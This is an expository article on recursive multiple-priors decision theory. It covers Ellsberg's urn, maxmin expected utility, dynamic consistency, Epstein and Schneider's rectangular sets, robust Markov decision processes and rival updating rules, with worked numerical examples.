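# Recursive multiple priors: rectangular sets and dynamic consistency under ambiguity

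## Ambiguity aversion and the conflict between a plan and later choices

Recursive multiple priors is a model of decision-making over time under ambiguity, the economists' term for uncertainty in which an agent cannot settle on one probability for every event. The agent holds a set of priors, which are probability distributions over the possible states of the world before any information arrives. It judges each course of action by the lowest expected value that any prior in the set yields. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) derived the model from axioms. One of the central axioms rules out abandoning an earlier plan in response to news that the plan already took into account, which such an agent may otherwise want to do once it starts to learn.

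### Ellsberg's urn

The case for sets of priors goes back to a thought experiment in Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or green, in a proportion the agent does not know. The agent chooses between bets on the colour of one ball to be drawn at random. Each bet is an act, meaning a plan described by what it pays in each state. The act (1, 0, 1), for instance, pays 1 if the ball is red, nothing if it is blue and 1 if it is green.

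The agent faces two choices:

- a bet on red, (1, 0, 0), or a bet on blue, (0, 1, 0)
- a bet on red-or-green, (1, 0, 1), or a bet on blue-or-green, (0, 1, 1)

People typically choose red over blue, and blue-or-green over red-or-green. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experiments have confirmed this pattern. The usual explanation is that people prefer to know their odds. Red wins with probability 1/3, while blue could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Blue-or-green wins with probability 2/3, while red-or-green could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

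No single prior produces both choices. An agent that prefers red to blue must think red more probable than blue. If it also prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green, it must think P(blue) + P(green) is greater than P(red) + P(green), which makes blue more probable than red. Changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction, since every bet here pays one of the same two prizes. Ellsberg nevertheless considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and thought that many reasonable people would stand by it.

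The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under that principle, if two acts pay the same amount on some event, the size of that common payment does not affect which act the agent prefers. In the urn, the two choices differ only in the common payment on green, which rises from 0 to 1, yet the agent's preference between red and blue reverses.

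### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a standard reference after its publication in 1989, proposed that a person facing the urn has too little information to form one prior. The person considers a set of priors possible and, being averse to uncertainty, looks at the least favourable. If C is the set of priors and u the utility function, the value of an act f is

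V(f) = min over all p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. This is maxmin expected utility: the agent picks the act whose minimum is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences take this form, with C closed and convex, exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. Most of these are familiar from expected utility, but the axioms about mixtures of acts differ. In the standard theory, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act pays the same in every state, because mixing with any other act might provide a hedge. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

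Suppose, as Epstein and Schneider do, that the agent puts the probability of red at 1/3 and allows the probability of blue to lie anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2, as if the urn held between 15 and 45 blue balls. Let utility equal the payment. A bet that pays 1 on blue is then worth 1/6, and so is the same bet on green. An act that pays 1/2 on blue and 1/2 on green hedges between these bets and is worth 1/3, because the probabilities of blue and green always sum to 2/3. The same set of priors also produces Ellsberg's choices, since a bet on red is worth 1/3 against 1/6 for blue, and a bet on blue-or-green is worth 2/3 against 1/2 for red-or-green.

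### What happens when the agent learns something

So far the agent chooses once and then sees the ball. Adding time to the model requires an information tree, which is the fixed order in which the agent will learn things (technical papers call it a filtration), and a rule for revising the set of priors. The most common rule is prior-by-prior updating, also called full Bayesian updating. The agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set, then evaluates each option by its minimum expected utility over the updated priors.

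The rule retains even priors under which the event that occurred was very unlikely, which may seem too inclusive. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends this on the ground that a cautious agent would not discard a prior unless sure that it was wrong. She also derives the rule from a condition on preferences. Suppose the agent would be indifferent between an act and a sure payment after learning that an event occurred. Then, before learning anything, it should be indifferent between that payment and an act that matches the original if the event occurs and makes the payment otherwise. When every prior gives the event positive probability, this condition holds exactly when the agent updates prior by prior. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, derive the same rule by pairing the maxmin agent with a stricter ranking, which counts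 one act as better than another only if it is better under every prior.

Pires's condition links uncertain acts to certain payments. It does not determine whether the agent will rank two uncertain acts the same way before and after the news, so the agent's later choices can conflict with the original plan.

**Dynamic consistency:** if the agent will prefer one act to another whatever it learns next, it prefers that act now.

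**Consequentialism:** after an event, the agent's preferences ignore what acts would have paid had the event not happened.

Together they justify backward induction, in which the agent solves a decision problem from its last choice to its first. The agent can solve the rest of the tree as a separate problem, and the solution will agree with the best overall plan.

An agent with a single prior and Bayes' rule has both properties. Consequentialism is immediate, because Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every state that the news has excluded. Dynamic consistency follows from the law of iterated expectations. If the agent is about to learn whether an event E has happened, the expected value of any act f splits into

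E[f] = P(E) · E[f | E] + P(not E) · E[f | not E].

The weights P(E) and P(not E) are the same for every act, so if f does at least as well as g on both branches, its weighted average must be at least as high.

Conversely, an agent that obeys expected utility at every point of the tree is dynamically consistent only if it updates by Bayes' rule, as Epstein and Schneider note. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, and economists still use it that way. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) uses it to test whether someone who seems to misread signals is really a Bayesian with an unusual view of where the signals come from. An agent with many priors that gave up dynamic consistency would therefore lose the main argument for updating by Bayes' rule.

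### The urn in two steps

Epstein and Schneider add one step to Ellsberg's urn. After the draw, the agent learns whether the ball is green before it sees the exact colour. The set of priors is the one above, with the probability of blue between 1/6 and 1/2, and the agent updates prior by prior.

The table gives the probability of winning each bet under three of the priors, each described by the corresponding urn. The last row gives each bet's lowest probability of winning across the whole set of priors, which is the bet's value to a maxmin agent.

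| Blue balls | Green balls | Red-or-green, at the start | Blue-or-green, at the start | Red-or-green, after "not green" | Blue-or-green, after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 45 | 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Value (lowest) | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **2/5** | **1/3** |

At the start, the agent prefers blue-or-green to red-or-green, by 2/3 to 1/2. If it hears "green", both bets have won and the agent is indifferent. If it hears "not green", it prefers red-or-green, by 2/5 to 1/3. The agent violates dynamic consistency because it ranks red-or-green lower at the start, even though that bet is at least as good whatever the agent hears and strictly better in one case.

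The conflict arises because the news removes a hedge. At the start, a shortage of blue balls cannot hurt the bet on blue-or-green, because every ball that is not blue or red is green. If the urn has 15 blue balls, the chance of blue after "not green" is only 1/3, but the initial chance of green is 1/2, so the bet wins with probability 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 1 = 2/3. With 45 blue balls, the chance of blue after "not green" is 3/5 and the initial chance of green is only 1/6, so the probability of winning is again 5/6 · 3/5 + 1/6 · 1 = 2/3. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, green can no longer compensate for a shortage of blue, and the agent is left with a bet on blue alone, whose odds are ambiguous. Machina and Siniscalchi describe this as the news breaking the complementarity between the two colours.

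The law of iterated expectations holds for each prior separately, but it need not hold for the minimum expectation over the set of priors, because the prior that is worst for an act overall need not be the worst for it on each branch.

The reversal also does not depend on a particular range of priors. Hanany and Klibanoff obtain it with a narrower interval, from 1/4 to 5/12. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, obtains it with the widest one, in which the urn may hold no blue balls. For any interval from 1/3 − d to 1/3 + d, the value after "not green" is (1/3)/(2/3 + d) for red and (1/3 − d)/(2/3 − d) for blue. The value for red is higher for every d above zero, so even slight ambiguity produces the reversal.

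### Why the reversal matters

An agent of this kind can be worse off, by its own evaluation, for receiving free, accurate information. If it isn't told whether the ball is green, it keeps the bet on blue-or-green, worth 2/3. If it is told and can still switch, it will end up holding the bet on red-or-green, which it values at 1/2 before the information arrives. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 1/6 to avoid being told. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, shows more generally that a single agent always welcomes information exactly when one direction of dynamic consistency holds.

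Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat this aversion to information as a reason to doubt that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Siniscalchi replies, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, that the agent avoids the information in order to commit to its plan. That seems right about the urn, because an agent that could bind itself to blue-or-green would not be harmed by learning whether the ball is green. But Siniscalchi thereby concedes that the agent needs to bind itself, which a Bayesian never does.

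Similar reversals are a practical concern in statistics, where researchers often choose decision rules by their worst-case performance. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that meets every condition. They note that worst-case rules over several priors are not always dynamically consistent when each prior is updated separately.

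### Three things an agent cannot always have together

No updating rule can remove the problem as long as the agent keeps Ellsberg's choices and consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff give a version of the argument, as does Galanis, and it doesn't depend on any formula for updating. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, what the bets would have paid on green no longer matters, so it must rank red against blue the same way whether green would have paid 0 or 1. If it ranks red at least as high as blue, dynamic consistency requires it to rank red-or-green at least as high as blue-or-green at the start, but Ellsberg's agent strictly prefers blue-or-green. If it ranks blue at least as high as red, dynamic consistency requires it to rank the bet on blue at least as high as the bet on red at the start, but Ellsberg's agent strictly prefers the bet on red.

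A rival rule, maximum-likelihood updating, moves the conflict from one case to the other. Under this rule the agent keeps only the priors that gave the highest probability to what happened. After the agent learns "not green", the only prior left is the one with 45 blue balls, so the agent prefers to bet on blue, which now has probability 3/5, than on red, which has 2/5. This matches its plan if green would have paid 1, but if green would have paid 0, it had planned to bet on red.

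Siniscalchi concludes that a modeller can have any two of three things: dynamic consistency, consequentialism and full generality in attitudes to ambiguity. For a maxmin agent, full generality means freedom to hold any set of priors under any information tree. (The argument takes for granted that the agent values a plan only by what it pays in each state. Dropping that assumption is a further way out, though few have taken it.)

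Whether the conflict arises depends on the tree. Suppose the agent has the same set of priors as before but first learns whether the ball is *red*. If it is not red, blue-or-green is certain to win, and red-or-green is worth 1/4. Since every prior gives red a chance of 1/3, working backwards gives blue-or-green a value of 2/3 · 1 = 2/3 and red-or-green a value of 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/2, the same values as at the start. There is no conflict because the news no longer separates blue from green. An agent that wants to avoid the conflict under several trees has far fewer sets of priors to choose from. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) draws on earlier work by Ellis to show that, in a statistical problem where every observation is possible in every state, no set of priors passes Epstein and Schneider's test for two different orders of learning unless the agent starts from a single prior.

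The main positions differ in what they give up. Epstein and Schneider keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but for a given tree they allow only rectangular sets of priors. Hanany and Klibanoff allow any set and give up consequentialism, so the agent's later preferences may depend on its earlier plan and the options it had. Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency, with an agent that foresees its own changes of mind and plans around them. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory from AI alignment research, also allows arbitrary sets, and its updates keep track of the value at stake on branches that did not happen.

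## Epstein and Schneider's answer: restrict the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider make the agent's later choices match its plan by restricting which sets of priors it may hold. A set must contain every combination of a belief about the coming news with beliefs about what follows each piece of news, so that the worst case for the whole plan always consists of the worst cases at each step. They derive this property from axioms on preferences.

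### The axioms

An act h now gives the agent something to consume in every period, written h_t for period t. The agent has a preference ordering at every node of a fixed information tree, and five axioms govern these orderings:

- Conditional preference: the ordering at a node depends only on what the agent knows there and on what acts will still pay from there on. This is consequentialism.
- Multiple priors: at every node, the ordering satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility.
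- Risk preference: where acts involve only known odds, the way the agent trades off one period against the next is the same in every state and at every date.
- Dynamic consistency: the property defined earlier holds for any two acts that pay the same up to now. If the later preference is strict on some event that the agent thinks possible, the preference now is strict too.
- Full support: the agent regards every event in the tree as possible.

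Full support is assumed for simplicity, and the risk preference axiom does not concern ambiguity, so the result depends mainly on dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider give two reasons for assuming it. Without it, a modeller needs a further theory of how the agent's earlier and later selves settle their disagreements. Economists also disagree about how to update a set of priors, so it is natural to ask whether dynamic consistency determines a rule, as it does for an agent with one prior.

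### Rectangular sets

Suppose the agent is about to learn whether an event E has happened. Its set of priors C is rectangular if, for any three priors m, p and q in C, the set also contains the mixture

m(E) · p(· | E) + m(not E) · q(· | not E).

The prior m gives the probability of the news, p the beliefs after one answer, and q the beliefs after the other. If all three are the same prior, the mixture is that prior. The condition matters when they differ, because C must then contain a prior assembled from parts of different priors.

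In a longer tree the same condition applies at every node. Let E_1, …, E_n be the things the agent may learn next. Write C_t for its set of priors at the node, C_t⁺¹ for its one-step-ahead beliefs there, meaning the probabilities it allows for E_1, …, E_n, and C_{t+1}(E_i) for its updated set after E_i. Then rectangularity requires

C_t = { Σ m(E_i) · p_i : m in C_t⁺¹, and p_i in C_{t+1}(E_i) for each i }.

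The set on the right always contains C, so C is rectangular exactly when it also contains that set. Any set of priors that is not rectangular has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with a triangle whose corners stand for red, blue and green, and whose points are probability distributions over the three colours. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is green. Its one-step-ahead beliefs are a range of probabilities for green, which forms a strip parallel to the side opposite the green corner. Its beliefs after "not green" are a range of odds for red against blue, which forms a wedge with its point at the green corner. A rectangular set is the four-sided region where the strip and the wedge overlap. The urn's original set is only a line segment between opposite corners of this region, because every prior in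 it gives red a probability of 1/3. The hull is the whole region.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem states that an agent satisfies the five axioms exactly when it has a discount factor β, a utility function u and a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors C with full support, and values an act at every node by

V_t(h) = min over p in C_t of E_p[ Σ β^(s−t) · u(h_s) ],

where the sum runs over the periods s from t onwards and C_t comes from prior-by-prior updating of C. The preferences determine C and β uniquely, and u up to its scale and zero point. Because C is rectangular, the same values satisfy a recursion:

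V_t(h) = min over m in C_t⁺¹ of E_m[ u(h_t) + β · V_{t+1}(h) ].

To value an act today, the agent needs only its beliefs about the next step and the values it will assign then.

Prior-by-prior updating thus follows from the theorem. Sarin and Wakker had already observed in a special setting that rectangular sets give dynamic consistency. Wakai independently reached a similar characterisation while studying when agents with many priors would refuse to trade.

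The recursion implies dynamic consistency because raising V_{t+1} on every branch cannot lower the minimum. The proof in the other direction starts from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which implies that the agent applies the maxmin rule at every node with some set of priors. The theorem does not link the sets at different nodes, but dynamic consistency does. If two acts pay the same now and have the same value on every branch next period, they must have the same value today. Today's value of the future is therefore an increasing function of tomorrow's values.

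Epstein and Schneider then show that this function is a minimum of expectations. Multiplying all of tomorrow's values by a positive number multiplies the result by that number, and adding a constant to them adds the same constant to the result. The result for the average of two lists of tomorrow's values is never less than the average of their separate results. These properties imply that the function is the minimum expectation over some closed, convex set of probabilities for the next step. We can see from acts whose uncertainty ends at the next step that this set is the agent's set of one-step-ahead beliefs.

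Today's value is found by minimising over later beliefs on each branch, then minimising the expectation of those minima over one-step-ahead beliefs. Because the agent minimises separately on each branch, the result equals a single minimum over all combinations of one-step-ahead and later beliefs. Today's value is also the minimum over C_t. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, only one closed, convex set can represent given preferences, so C_t must be the set of all those combinations, which is the definition of rectangularity.

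### Building a set one step at a time

Any choice of which one-step-ahead probabilities to allow at each node determines exactly one rectangular set, even if the choices vary from node to node. The modeller builds this set backwards from the end of the tree, combining the allowed probabilities at each node with the sets already built for the branches that follow. The result contains every prior whose one-step-ahead probabilities are allowed at every node.

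The simplest example in the 2003 paper is an ambiguous random walk. A quantity starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 in each period. The agent allows the probability of an upward step to lie anywhere between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity. With κ = 0 this is an ordinary random walk. With κ = 0.2 the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rectangular set includes priors under which it varies within that range from one period to the next, depending in any way on past steps. If the agent's payoff is the final position after two steps, it uses 0.4 for both steps and values the act at −0.4. If the agent instead bets that the walk will return to zero after two steps, it loses when the second step goes in the same direction as the first, so it uses a probability of 0.6 for an upward second step after an upward first step and 0.4 after a downward one.

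The limits can also depend on history. In another of their examples, a quantity such as income tends to return to its normal level, but the agent is unsure how fast. Suppose between 50% and 90% of any deviation remains in the next period. When income is 10 below normal, the worst case is that it will still be 9 below. When it is 10 above, the worst case is that it will be only 5 above. The agent therefore acts as if low income lasts longer than high income, and its choices are still dynamically consistent.

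### What the restriction costs

The agent values the bets under the hull by working backwards. After "not green", red-or-green is worth 2/5 and blue-or-green 1/3, and after "green" both are worth 1. The lowest initial probability of green is 1/6, so at the start red-or-green is worth 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/2 and blue-or-green is worth 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 1/3 = 4/9. The agent now prefers red-or-green from the start and keeps to it, but no longer makes Ellsberg's choice of blue-or-green.

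| Bet | Value under the original priors | Value under the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue-or-green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Using the hull doesn't change the values of the two ambiguous bets, but it lowers the values of the two bets whose odds the agent knew. In the hull's worst prior for blue-or-green, the probability of green comes from the urn with 15 green balls, and the odds of red against blue come from the urn with 45. Together they describe an urn with 50 red balls, although the agent knows that there are 30.

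The effect can be drastic when there is more ambiguity. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, let the number of blue balls be anything from 0 to 60. Under the hull, a bet on blue-or-green is worth 0 and a bet on red is worth 1/9, so the agent prefers a known chance of 1/3 to a known chance of 2/3. They accept this reversal as a sign that the early news has made the situation more ambiguous. They also quote the contrary view of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

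The same kind of problem arises with a coin. Suppose the agent is sure that the coin has one fixed bias, but knows only that its chance of heads, θ, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if two flips match. The chance of a match is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is always between 0.5 and 0.52, so the bet's worst-case value is 0.5. After the first flip, the bet depends only on the second, and the lowest chance of a match is 0.4 whether the first was heads or tails. The agent therefore prefers the bet to a sure payment of 0.45 before the first flip, but prefers the payment after either result.

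The hull lets the bias change between flips, so the bet is worth 0.4 throughout. It is the same set as the first two steps of the ambiguous random walk with κ = 0.2. The worst prior for this bet makes heads less likely after heads and more likely after tails. Using the hull restores dynamic consistency, but an agent that knew the chance of a match to within 0.02 must now allow anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent also no longer believes that the order of the flips is irrelevant, because one prior in the hull gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36 and tails-then-heads a probability of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16.

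Another drawback is that a hull fits only one information tree. The urn's original set is already rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, while the hull built for news about green is not. A bet on blue-or-green is therefore worth 2/3 if the news about red comes first and 4/9 if the news about green comes first, even though the agent eventually learns the exact colour either way. An agent that builds a new hull for each tree also still has a reason to avoid information, because the better of the two bets is worth 2/3 without early news and 1/2 with news about green, the same loss of 1/6 as before. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares acts only within a single tree.

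The dependence on the tree is easy to overlook. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* notes that statisticians often call a set of priors rectangular without specifying a tree. In games, players may learn things in different orders, so their trees can differ. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) suggests restoring dynamic consistency by restricting each player's beliefs about the others' strategies to fit that player's own tree.

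### The authors' replies

Epstein and Schneider themselves present the reversal of Ellsberg's choice in the urn example, and they concede that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency "problematic" in some settings. In their view, this happens when people have firm intuitions about a bet that the next piece of news will not settle. Learning "not green" leaves open whether a bet on red-or-green has won, and Ellsberg's choice reflects an intuition about that bet as a whole, which beliefs about single steps cannot express. They think such cases matter less in macroeconomics and finance, where modellers usually describe beliefs one period at a time and solve backwards anyway.

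They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent thinks possible from the priors that represent its preferences. Their example is an agent that considers every law within a certain statistical distance of a reference model, as in Hansen and Sargent's work on robust control. That set is not rectangular, but the agent can derive one-step-ahead beliefs from it and then use the hull. On this reading, the agent with the coin need not believe that the bias changes, and the hull contains additional priors because the agent reasons backwards. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives a similar interpretation in statistics, where a researcher who waits for the data and then guards against the worst updated prior chooses as if she had planned ahead with the hull.

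Epstein and Schneider found no intuitive choice that the hull would contradict in the robust-control example, though they admit they cannot prove there is none. The hull does seem to contradict an intuitive choice in the coin example. Someone who is sure that the bias is fixed has a good reason to value the match at 0.5. The distinction between laws and priors explains how the agent arrives at 0.4, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept that figure.

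In the ambiguous random walk, the agent never learns, because the range stays the same however many steps it has seen. To model learning, Epstein and Schneider let the one-step-ahead beliefs respond to the data. A theory of learning is a rule that assigns to each history a set of beliefs about the next step, and every such rule yields a rectangular set and consistent choices. The axioms do not determine which rule to use, whereas a single prior fixes in advance how a Bayesian will respond to any evidence. In their 2007 paper *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider proposed a rule in which the agent keeps only those theories that pass a likelihood test against the data and forms its one-step-ahead beliefs from them.

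Ambiguity may also remain even with unlimited data, because in the infinite-horizon version of the model the priors in the set need not converge on the same forecasts. In the ambiguous random walk with κ = 0.2, for instance, the long-run share of upward steps is certain to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 but need not settle on any one number. A companion paper by Epstein and Schneider (2003) studies repeated independent experiments and the law of large numbers in this setting.

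### Deriving the hull from other axioms

Bastianello and colleagues later tried to justify the enlargement itself. They treat each prior as the opinion of an expert, such as a climate scientist advising a government. The government follows the experts when they are unanimous and otherwise chooses the policy with the best worst case. Bastianello and colleagues make this procedure dynamically consistent by adding experts under two conditions. Coherence requires the larger group to keep the original group's unanimous judgements about how likely each piece of news is and which policy is better once the news has arrived. Prudence requires that the larger group never agree on something that divided the original group, so no expert loses a veto.

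Adding as many experts as these conditions permit produces exactly the rectangular hull. Each new expert combines one original member's probabilities for the news with other members' updated opinions, possibly from a different member for each piece of news. But the conditions do not preserve every unanimous judgement made before the news. In the urn example, all the original experts agree that blue-or-green is twice as likely as red, but the enlarged group still bets on red.

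Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos start from a set of probability laws that the agent receives as information. Dynamic consistency may force the agent to hold priors outside that set, but under further axioms the priors stay within the set's hull. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), Marinacci, Principi and Stanca look beyond the maxmin rule and derive a generalised form of rectangularity. They find that, under a standard monotonicity condition, any recursive model of consumption over time implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that becoming better off by a sure amount does not change the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

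### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers use the same condition in Markov decision processes, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, the agent knows only that these transition probabilities lie in some set, and it seeks the policy with the best worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the standard rectangular model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In that model, an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities independently for each state and action, so a backward recursion can find the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément also proves that, for closed, convex sets, the recursion gives the right answer for all possible rewards only if the adversary can choose independently for each state. Without rectangularity, even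 finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Recent papers handle some non-rectangular cases. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for evaluating policies when the set is defined by a certain kind of bound on the uncertainty. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, like the coin's bias, and judges policies by their long-run average reward. It shows that a policy is optimal if it learns well enough whichever probabilities in the set are the true ones, which is possible when, roughly, no early mistake traps the agent for good. Such a policy can do badly while it is still exploring, so Wang and Si also construct one that keeps its early losses within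 a fixed bound.

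## Rival answers in economics, and what experiments show

Epstein and Schneider's agent keeps to its plans but can no longer make Ellsberg's choices. Other economists keep the original set of priors for the urn, which holds 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 blue ones, and give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency instead. Critics of the whole literature conclude that Ellsberg's choices were a mistake.

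### Giving up consequentialism

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues against consequentialism with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, because a toss is fair. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then argues that she should toss again, since she preferred a toss to simply giving his sister the treat. The mother refuses because he has already had his chance, whereas a consequentialist mother would have to toss again every time her daughter won.

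The agent's preferences are not separable across events, meaning that how much it likes an outcome on one branch depends on what the other branches offered. Machina argues that it makes no sense to allow such preferences at the start and then require the agent to ignore the other branches once the news arrives. On his view, a risk the agent has already run can still affect its later choices. In the urn example, an agent holding the bet on blue-or-green would have won a prize if green had been drawn, while an agent holding the bet on blue alone would have won nothing. The two may therefore choose differently after learning "not green".

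In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) study updating rules that use one fixed act h. After an event E, the agent ranks f above g if it originally preferred "f on E, h elsewhere" to "g on E, h elsewhere". Suppose h always pays 1. After "not green", the agent compares red-or-green with blue-or-green, as it did at the start, and bets on blue, as it would under maximum-likelihood updating. If h always pays 0, the agent compares red alone with blue alone and bets on red, as if the urn had 15 blue balls.

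Because h stays the same whatever the agent had planned, these rules still satisfy consequentialism, and each overturns one of the two plans. The obvious repair is to let h be the act the agent chose, as Machina and Schmeidler did in 1992. That preserves every plan, but the agent's preferences after the news may no longer fit the maxmin rule. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no updating rule that keeps preferences maxmin can always preserve the ranking of all the available acts that agree with the plan outside E.

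Hanany and Klibanoff therefore ask for less. They require only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as any other available act that pays the same outside E. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the priors under which the plan does at least as well as those alternatives.
2. Update these priors by Bayes' rule, and note the lowest value that any of them gives the plan.
3. Update every prior in the original set, and keep those that give the plan at least that value.

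This is the most inclusive of their rules because it discards only as many priors as consistency requires. In the urn, it gives these results after "not green".

| Green would have paid | Plan | Urns the agent keeps | Value of red | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 15 to 30 blue balls | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Blue | 30 to 45 blue balls | 2/5 | 1/2 |

Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that the agent must hold different beliefs in the two cases if it makes both of Ellsberg's choices and carries both out. Without that option, the agent could keep only the urn with 30 blue balls in both cases, since red and blue tie under it. In the present urn, the third option pays 0.55 if the ball is red or blue, and the same as the other bets if it is green. The agent's initial choices do not change. But to carry out the plan to bet on red, it can now keep only priors that give red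 a chance of at least 0.55 after the news, and to carry out the plan to bet on blue, only priors that give blue at least 0.55. No prior does both, so the same news must leave the agent with two sets of priors that have no member in common.

The updated beliefs must also depend on which options were available. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no maxmin updating rule based only on the event and the plan can preserve every optimal plan. Where the set of priors is already rectangular for the news in question, this dependence disappears and their most inclusive rule becomes prior-by-prior updating. Their theory thus agrees with Epstein and Schneider's wherever the latter applies, and also covers sets of priors that Epstein and Schneider exclude.

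Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an early draft of their critique, object that such an agent honours sunk costs. In their example, adapted to the present urn, the agent may first pay 3 to raise its payoff on green from 0 to 10. It then learns whether the ball is green and, if not, chooses between a bet that pays 10 on red and one that pays 10 on blue. If it pays the 3, its best plan is to bet on blue, worth 20/3 − 3 = 11/3. If it does not, its best plan is to bet on red, worth 10/3. So after learning "not green", the agent's choice of bet depends on whether it paid, although the two cases now differ only by the 3 already spent.

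The label is a little unfair, because the agent would behave the same way if the improvement on green had been free. It is influenced by the lost hedge, not the money. But the underlying objection still applies, since Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and both versions of the agent have learned the same fact. They add that the rule is circular as a guide to action. The agent must work out its best plan before it can know what to believe, and it then uses those beliefs to justify following the plan. A Bayesian can wait to see what happens and solve only the part of the problem that remains.

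### Robust control

A similar dependence on branches that can no longer be reached appears in Hansen and Sargent's robust control models, which macroeconomists use for agents that distrust their own model of the economy. The agent considers every probability law within a certain distance of a reference model, as if an adversary could distort that model by a fixed total amount and did so wherever it would hurt the agent's plan most.

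Epstein and Schneider describe an updating rule in which the agent first finds its best plan and the probability law under which that plan does worst. At each later point, the agent measures how far that law's remaining forecasts are from the reference model's, and considers only the updated laws within that distance of the reference model. The original plan remains optimal, but the ranking of other acts may change over time.

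Epstein and Schneider object with an example about saving. Two people have the same preferences and the same reference model. In the next period either event *a* or event *b* will occur, and the two people face the same prices except for the price of consumption in *b*. Their initial wealth is such that both have the same amount left after the first period. If *a* occurs, they then have the same wealth, prices and information, yet their later consumption differs. This is because the price in *b* affected how the imagined adversary divided its budget between the branches, and therefore which laws each person still considers after *a*.

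Machina would not count this against the model, since agents with non-separable preferences are supposed to behave this way. But the mother in his story has a reason to remember the toss, namely that it was fair to her son. It is harder to see why a saver should care about a price that never applied. Epstein and Schneider also point out that explaining why an agent sticks to one plan is too easy a test, because a Bayesian whose prior was the single worst law would stick to it too. They concede that the choice between the models depends on the application, and that either form of consistency is enough for a single planning problem.

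### Planning around later changes of mind

Siniscalchi's agent gives up dynamic consistency but foresees its own changes of mind. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this kind of planning in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The agent starts from the last choices in the tree, works out what it will do there, and rules out every plan it would not carry through. It then picks the best remaining plan according to its present preferences.

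Foresight protects the agent from a trap that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe. Suppose it can take the bet on red-or-green now, or pay 0.01 to learn whether the ball is green and then choose between red-or-green and blue-or-green. An agent without foresight pays, because it plans to take blue-or-green, worth 2/3. If it then learns that the ball is not green, it switches to red-or-green. Whatever the ball's colour, it ends up 0.01 worse off than if it had taken red-or-green at the start. Siniscalchi's agent foresees the switch and takes red-or-green at once.

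The value of a decision tree to this agent depends on when the agent must choose as well as on which acts are possible. Siniscalchi therefore starts from preferences over whole trees and shows which assumptions about them characterise such planning. An observer who knew how the agent ranked trees at the outset could infer its later behaviour from which future choices it would prefer to rule out. The result does not depend on the maxmin rule or any particular way of updating.

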